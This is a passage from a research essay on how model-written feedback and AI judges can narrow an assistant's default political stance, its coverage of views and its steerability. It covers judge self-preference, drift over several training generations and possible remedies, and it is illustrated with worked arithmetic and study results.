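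Among the 19 judges with reasonably stable answers, those that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of comparisons of individual qualities, such as specificity. For example, all 19 found one home workout plan more specific, but they split 8–11 on which plan was better. To explain the disagreements, Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each judge gave to each quality. The weights were stable within each judge but differed considerably between judges. One of Google's Gemma models gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

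On contested questions, two judges could also agree that one answer about compulsory voting is more balanced and the other more decisive, and still pick different winners. The choice of judge could then decide whether training improves coverage. The study doesn't test this on opinions. The judges' agreement about qualities was also much lower for factual accuracy (64.2%), so on political questions they might also disagree about what an answer gets right.

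Cao and colleagues also found a way to change a judge's priorities without retraining it. They kept the judge's comparisons of qualities and learned new weights from labels with a known source, such as people's preferences. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. With 256 labels per dataset, this worked better than retraining for all four judges they compared. A developer could perhaps use a few hundred human labels to bring a judge's priorities closer to the public's. But the judge would still apply a single set of priorities, so this could correct a lean without restoring disagreement.

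Judges also favour answers from their own family of models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. A simple count would have made Qwen look very biased because its answers were better, so they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. On average, answers did 6.7 percentage points better with a judge from their own family than with other judges. The advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the families, and it remained after the researchers controlled for human judgments of quality.

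Familiarity may explain much of the preference judges show for text from their own model family. Such text was about twice as predictable per token to the judge, and the family effect shrank by 61% when the researchers accounted for predictability. A preference for predictable text can still affect which candidate wins when all the candidates come from one model and family no longer distinguishes them. An unusual argument against compulsory voting might then lose to a common one that is no better. Awuni and colleagues used general prompts, so this is only a plausible extension of their result.

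Training can amplify a small preference. Suppose a judge that should be indifferent between two views chooses the more familiar one 56.7% of the time, the same 6.7 points above even. Under the one-round formula with a beta of 0.1, an assistant that starts out evenly split would then give the familiar view about 94% of the time.

The judges' choices also often depended on the order of the two answers, and swapping them changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. If a developer randomises the order, these reversals have much the same effect as the random label flips in *AlpacaFarm*.

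### Agreeing for different reasons

Model critics write reasons for their verdicts, and an assistant can learn both. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, asked people and models to judge 500 short moral situations and, for some types of situation, to choose reasons from a fixed list that included harm, dishonesty and broken promises. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority human verdict 88% to 89% of the time.

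Their reasons matched much less. In everyday moral cases, the overlap between two people's chosen reasons averaged 0.42, where 1 means identical choices. The overlap averaged 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the three leading models. So the leading models chose more similar reasons than people did, even though each came from a different company. Smaller open models were less consistent, and on questions of fairness their reasons agreed less often than people's did.

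This suggests that feedback could reduce coverage without changing any verdicts. Three critics might approve the same answers that people would and still recommend the same few considerations each time they rewrite an answer. But only five people supplied the human judgments, three for each situation, and a larger group might have given more varied reasons. The models also chose from a list instead of writing critiques. To measure the effect on coverage, researchers would have to train assistants on rewritten answers and count the views before and after.

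### Training the same model on different feedback

To isolate the effect of who labels the data, a researcher could take one starting model, one set of prompts and one set of candidates, and train one copy on people's labels and another on a model's. The researcher could then ask both copies survey questions, count the views in their answers and ask them to argue for other positions. Dubois and colleagues trained such copies in *AlpacaFarm*, but measured how much people liked the answers instead of running these tests.

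*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) has a similar design and does measure opinions. It describes experiments in which pairs of copies of the same base model received the same training questions and candidate answers, but one copy learned from feedback with a large Democratic majority and the other from feedback with a large Republican one. The tests used 160 survey questions that divide the two parties and hadn't appeared in training. The copy with mostly Democratic feedback chose answers with relatively more Democratic support, and stronger training drove the copies further apart.

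The contrast was deliberately stronger than anything in today's market for AI. Some differences between the copies could be accidents of training, because the researchers didn't train pairs of copies on identical mixes of feedback for comparison. But accidents would be unlikely to push the copies consistently towards their own side. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that a judge's lean can change an assistant's default stance even when the candidates stay the same. It compares political mixes of feedback rather than people with models, and it doesn't measure coverage or steerability.

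A fair comparison with people would also have to specify how their disagreements are handled. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about variation in human labels, cites evidence that when labels are combined, models are rewarded equally for decisive choices whether or not people agree. A majority vote could therefore make human feedback look as uniform as a model's. An experiment would need to include individual human labels as well as majority votes. Otherwise, researchers might wrongly conclude that it makes no difference whether labels come from people or models.

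#### What Alpaca and Tulu can show

Published results allow one rough comparison between assistants trained on different example answers. Sorensen and colleagues tested Alpaca and Tulu, both built on LLaMA, Meta's first model of that name. Alpaca learned from 52,000 examples written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, according to Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023). Tulu is an earlier relative of Tulu 2. If people wrote a larger share of Tulu's examples, and model-written examples were the main cause of narrow defaults, Alpaca should have the narrower defaults.

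| Measure | LLaMA base model | Alpaca | Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from Americans' answers | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Distance from Japanese answers | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Distance from German answers | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Distance from people on the personality test | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Entropy on the survey (people: 0.96–0.99) | 1.38 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| Entropy on the personality test (people: 1.23) | 1.40 | 1.02 | 0.78 |

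By Jensen-Shannon distance, both assistants were further from people than the base model was. Tulu was further away than Alpaca, and its answers were less varied. On the survey, Alpaca's answers were still more varied than people's, which is a little surprising because text-davinci-003 was extremely confident in the polls that Santurkar and colleagues used. Alpaca may have learned text-davinci-003's style without picking up all of its certainty, although the survey questions were different.

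The comparison is much less informative than it looks, because models wrote some of Tulu's examples. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which introduced Tulu, and *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the paper on Tulu 2, both describe Tulu's training data as a mixture of human-written data and three datasets containing text from OpenAI's models. Both assistants therefore learned from examples written by OpenAI models, though the models were partly different. The two sets of examples also covered different tasks. Tulu's included large collections built for testing language skills, and training on questions with one right answer could make a model more decisive about opinions too.

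Sorensen and colleagues group both assistants with RLHF models in their table of results, but neither went through preference training, so the results can't show what happens when a model supplies the preference labels. They suggest that an assistant can move away from public opinion when it learns only from example answers, and that the assistant trained entirely on a model's answers isn't necessarily the narrower of the two.

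Tulu also has a training mixture written entirely by people. A better test would compare models trained from the same base model on that mixture and on the combined one. The combined mixture adds new tasks as well as new authors, so the ideal test would have people and a model answer the same prompts.

#### Reward models with different sources of labels

Yang's seven reward models offer at best a rough comparison of preference labels. The papers behind Starling and Ultra mention AI feedback in their titles, while the paper behind Beaver mentions human feedback. Beaver had the worst match with people on the PRISM questions, so human feedback evidently doesn't guarantee a good match.

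But a title doesn't establish where all of a reward model's labels came from, and Yang didn't group the models by source. The models also differ in size, underlying model, training prompts and the scale of their scores. Yang's two stereotype tests gave opposite results for Ultra and Beaver. On StereoSet, Ultra tended to score stereotyped statements above the alternatives, while Beaver showed no clear preference. On BBQ, Beaver tended to prefer stereotyped answers, while Ultra was among the more accurate models. To isolate the effect of the labels' source, researchers would have to train the same reward model twice on the same pairs of answers, changing only the source of the labels.

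The table below combines these results with the earlier evidence on coverage. "Measured" means an experiment trained a model on this kind of feedback and tested the kind of diversity in question. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from candidates, judges or the one-round formula, without such a test.

| Job of the model | Default stance | Coverage | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the candidates | Measured: with similar candidates, training barely changed the values in an assistant's answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Inferred: a judge can't reward a view that no candidate mentions | Inferred: examples drawn from similar candidates steered assistants poorly |
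| Labels or scores them | Inferred: model judges often take sides, and a change in the feedback's politics changes a model's stance | Measured for scores that reward coverage, which broadened answers; unknown for a general-purpose judge | Unknown: reward models respond weakly to descriptions of groups, but the effect on trained assistants is untested in these studies |
| Criticises and rewrites answers | Unknown | Inferred: leading models give more similar moral reasons than people do | Unknown |

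## Does the loss grow when each model labels data for the next?

When a model such as Claude helps train its successors, a small lean in its judgments might grow over several generations. Applying the one-round formula repeatedly gives a rough idea of how fast this could happen.

### Three generations by hand

When beta is 1, a much stronger penalty than developers normally use, each round multiplies the assistant's odds by the judge's odds. As before, the assistant starts by arguing for compulsory voting in 60% of its answers, or odds of 1.5. If a judge that also splits 60–40 labels the data for every generation, the odds grow to 2.25, 3.38 and 5.06, and the third model argues for compulsory voting about 84% of the time.

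The drift is faster if each model prefers a side in comparisons as often as it argues for that side in its own answers. For example, a model that argues for compulsory voting in 69% of its answers would also prefer that side in 69% of comparisons. Each round then squares the odds of arguing for compulsory voting, from 1.5 to 2.25, 5.06 and 25.6, so the third model argues for it about 96% of the time.

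*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a training method close to this. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it, and each round starts from the current model. With a beta of 1, each round squares the probability of every answer and then rescales. This favours the view with the likeliest individual texts, which isn't always the more common view. Suppose the 60% in favour is spread evenly over 100 essays, and the 40% against over only ten. Each essay against has a probability of 4%, compared with 0.6% for each essay in favour, so one round cuts the share in favour from 60% to 18%. A model trained this way could end up with whichever view it expresses in the most standard wording.

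The outcome also depends on which model the developer trains each time. The table gives the share of answers in favour of compulsory voting:

| Source of the labels | Model the developer trains | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 60–40 judge | Latest | 69% | 77% | 84% |
| Each model, by its own shares | Latest | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| Each model, by its own shares | Original | 69% | 77% | 84% |
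| The same 60–40 judge | Original | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| A 60–40 judge and a 40–60 judge in turn | Latest | 69% | 60% | 69% |

Restarting from the original model stops the drift if the same judge always labels the data. If the previous model labels it instead, restarting only slows the drift, because the labels pass the drift on to the next model.

Fresh human labels don't necessarily undo the loss either. If a crowd that splits 60–40 labels the next round for the assistant that has reached 96%, standard training moves it to about 97%, because the crowd's lean adds to the assistant's own. The same labels would bring it back to 69% if the developer restarted from the original model, or to 60% under preference matching, whose result doesn't depend on the starting model.

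Changes in coverage and steerability also compound. With the judge that prefers a both-sides answer to a one-sided one four to one, and beta at 1, coverage improves as the share of both-sides answers rises from 10% to 31%, 64% and 88% over three generations. If the same preference carries over fully to requests for a one-sided speech, steerability worsens as the share of faithful speeches falls from 70% to 37%, 13% and 4%.

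### Judges that lean different ways

The order of the judges makes no difference in this arithmetic, and opposite leans cancel out, so a 60–40 judge followed by a 40–60 judge leaves the assistant where it started. A developer who used a different model as judge in each generation might benefit, but only if the models' leans happened to cancel. Models from different companies often take the same side, so their leans could easily add up.

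Judges can also disagree within a single round. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied a loop that picks one of two conflicting scoring rules at random for each selection. They proved that the model can keep both kinds of answer indefinitely, roughly in proportion to how often each rule is used, as long as each rule gives low scores to the answers the other scores highest. With a single fixed rule, the model keeps only the answers that rule scores highest.

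The proof mainly concerns very large sets of candidate answers, but people usually compare between two and four. Suppose 60% of judges always pick an answer in favour of compulsory voting if they see one, 40% always pick one against, and each new model copies the answers chosen from the previous model's candidates. With four candidates per prompt, the share of answers in favour settles at about 68%. With two, it keeps rising towards 100%, because judges can only choose a side when the two answers disagree, and the majority wins 60% of those pairs.

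It also matters whether the judges work separately or one after the other. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, analysed a loop in which a developer filters a model's answers and the public then filters what the new model produces. In the long run, the only answers left are those that both sides rate most highly. If the two sides have no top-rated answers in common, the developer's favourites survive and the public can only choose among them. For example, if the developer likes balanced surveys and arguments for compulsory voting equally, while the public likes balanced surveys and arguments against it equally, only balanced surveys remain. Coverage is then excellent, but the default never varies. A company that lets a model filter answers before people see them gives that model the developer's role in this loop.

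### When a view disappears from the candidates

If each model, when judging, prefers each side as often as it argues for that side itself, the case against compulsory voting falls from 40% of answers to just under 4% in three rounds. The share of four-candidate sets that include it falls from 87% to 14%. A judge who disagrees can still reverse the trend at that point. If that judge preferred the opposing case nine times in ten, the share in favour would fall from 96% to 74% in one round.

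After two more rounds of self-judging, however, only about one answer in 430,000 would make the case against. A developer who sampled 40,000 candidates would probably see none that did, and no judge could then bring the case back by labeling them. The candidates therefore matter more with each generation. Asking a model for diverse candidates helps only if it can still write the missing view.

New answers from outside the loop can bring a view back. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which users pick the best of several outputs, the next model learns from their picks, and the users' tastes move towards whatever the model produces. Without outside data, an output with a large enough head start takes over completely, but with enough of it in every round, the loop settles at the same mix wherever it began.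 The paper is about human users, but a judge that changes with each new model would drift in a similar way. The experiments used images and short news texts, so they don't show how much outside data a loop would need to keep a range of political opinions.

A small calculation shows why the amount of human-written answers matters. Suppose each model still judges by its own shares, but people, who split 60–40 in favour of compulsory voting, write half of the answers that the next model learns from. The share in favour then settles at 75%, even if the first model never argued for it. If people write only a tenth of the answers, the final share depends on where the first model starts. Starting at 60% leads to about 96%, and starting at 10% leads to about 6%, so in both cases one view becomes rare but does not disappear.

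Outside data also works less well if people have already absorbed the model's opinions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) modelled people who consult an AI system that is learning from them. These people treat the system's view as independent evidence, although it partly reflects their own. With 100 people, the group settles on a false answer if the people and the system each give the other's reported beliefs more than a tenth of full weight. The paper also studied real conversations with GPT models and found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of users' messages after some new versions came out. These drops are weak evidence that users' beliefs had narrowed, because diversity also rose over time in some cases and a new version can change what people use a model for.

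### Experiments over several generations

None of the experiments below has each model judge political answers for the next and then measures the next model's opinions. The closest is *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026). It gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and then trained them with DPO on pairs in which the latest model's answer was always preferred to the original model's. When each round continued from the latest model, the trait often grew, in some runs to an extreme. If training restarted from the original model each round, the trait grew only with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and it stopped growing after the second round.

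Restarting worked better here than in the table above, where labels from the previous model keep the drift going. Each short round of training may have copied the trait imperfectly. The experiment also had no judge, because the latest model's answer won automatically. A judge with other preferences could slow or reverse the growth. As the trait grew, the models' word choices at first became less predictable, so a test of varied wording could have missed the change.

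The effect was much weaker when each new model learned only by imitating its predecessor's text, without preferences. Traits mostly persisted or faded, and only 12 of the 270 runs with free-form documents showed clear growth. Many of these exceptions were also hard to reproduce. When Roe and colleagues repeated one case of growing optimism with ten different random seeds, optimism did not grow in any of them.

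Recursive training on generated text can still change a model's politics. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained chains of small models on tweets by US senators. Each generation started from a fresh base model and learned from a growing pool of human and model-written tweets. A strong lean in the senators' tweets, whether left or right, shrank over the generations, while a moderate left-wing lean grew and a moderate right-wing lean reversed. Neutral tweets became more common and tweets from both extremes became rarer, so opinions can disappear while the average looks more balanced. No judge selected the better tweets in this loop, so the drift came from imperfect copying and the models' own tendencies.

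Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied gender bias by repeatedly training a small model on professional biographies it had written. They scored the gap between genders in how accurately the model identified people's professions. When the model wrote biographies by continuing the openings of real ones, and each round trained the latest model further, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 in five rounds. When training started over each round instead, the score rose to 17.9.

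Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting partly reduces the problem. The results from their other method, which generates biographies from three complete examples, fit that conclusion less well. The gap was back to 13.5 after five rounds of continuous training, but 18.9 with restarts. The continuously trained model also lost a lot of general knowledge, so its gap may be smaller partly because it had become worse at the task. As in the senators experiment, there were no preference labels. The results are evidence that stereotypes can grow under repeated training, but they are only an analogy for opinions.

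### Feedback that drives models apart

These experiments each follow a single line of models, but several companies train models on feedback from different users. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, two copies of the same model chose different answers on 12% to 41% of the test questions after training on user feedback, depending on the base model. The users were simulated from survey data, with 90% of them from one party. In a smaller test, raising the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 50 increased the disagreement from 21% to 33%, even though the users' opinions were no more extreme. When both copies learned from the same pooled feedback, they disagreed on only 4% of questions.

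People seem to choose models partly along party lines. In a related experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The researchers then simulated 5,000 users choosing among four models, each of which learned from its own users. Small differences between the models grew over time if users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. The researchers haven't tested whether real users would notice the differences between the copies they trained and switch models because of them.

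Models can grow more different from each other while each user sees less diversity. Suppose two assistants start out evenly split on compulsory voting, and one learns from a crowd that is 60% in favour and the other from a crowd that is 40% in favour. After three rounds with beta at 1, the first argues in favour 77% of the time and the second 23%. If they are equally popular, their combined answers match an evenly divided public, but someone who always uses the same assistant gets the same side about three times in four. If both assistants learned from the two crowds pooled together, each would stay evenly split. But if the pooled crowd split 60–40, both would end up at 77%, and switching between them would no longer help.

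### Undoing each loss

A user can often override a narrow default by asking for another view, as Bućan and colleagues found with commercial assistants. This works only while the model remains steerable, and training on opinions can also make it less steerable. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans. They then told each version to disregard earlier instructions and pick the other side's usual answer. Versions that had leaned Republican after each of two training stages switched on only 2% of the questions where they had given their own side's answer. Versions that had leaned Democratic after both stages switched on 14%, and versions that had stayed neutral switched on 58%.

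These versions started from a base model and had learned little except how to answer multiple-choice surveys, so a finished assistant would probably follow the instruction more often. Still, the experiment suggests that prompting may not override every default.

A developer can also retrain the model. Liu and colleagues made eleven versions with different political leans, and further training on a roughly even mix of example answers brought all of them back to balance. DPO on an even mix left them close to where they were, as the one-round formula predicts for an evenly split judge. The most partisan versions needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to return to balance. By the same formula, undoing three rounds of self-judging would take seven rounds with a 40–60 judge. When the training included GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model learns from its own sampled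 answers, some versions stayed unbalanced whatever the mix. The opposing answers may have become too rare among those samples.

Replacing only the political data may not be enough. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues had partisan models answer 5,000 questions about common sense, general knowledge or school maths, and trained smaller models on the answers. With all three kinds of question, the smaller models' opinions shifted towards those of the partisan models that trained them. The partisan models wrote answers rather than preference labels, so it is unclear whether a judge's choices between two maths solutions would have the same effect.

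The simplest remedy for lost coverage is to ask the model for more views. Prompting tests by Fu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues suggest that this helps only partly. Neither study tried it on a model that had learned from its own judgments for several generations. Such a model might have even less to add.

Lost steerability is the hardest for a user to repair, because users rely mainly on instructions and the model no longer follows them faithfully. The developer could train the model on new human data, an approach that Spectrum Tuning's success on finished assistants gives some support. But that experiment tested short answers after ordinary post-training, so we don't know whether such training would restore a model's ability to write a good speech against compulsory voting after several rounds of model-written feedback.

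The developer could instead go back to an earlier model. Liu and colleagues tried a partial version of this by scaling down the changes from the last training stage. In models with two stages of training, this switched about half of the answers when the last stage had reversed an earlier lean, but almost none when both stages had leaned the same way. They measured political lean rather than steerability, but in either case an earlier model would help only if the developer had kept one from before the problem began.
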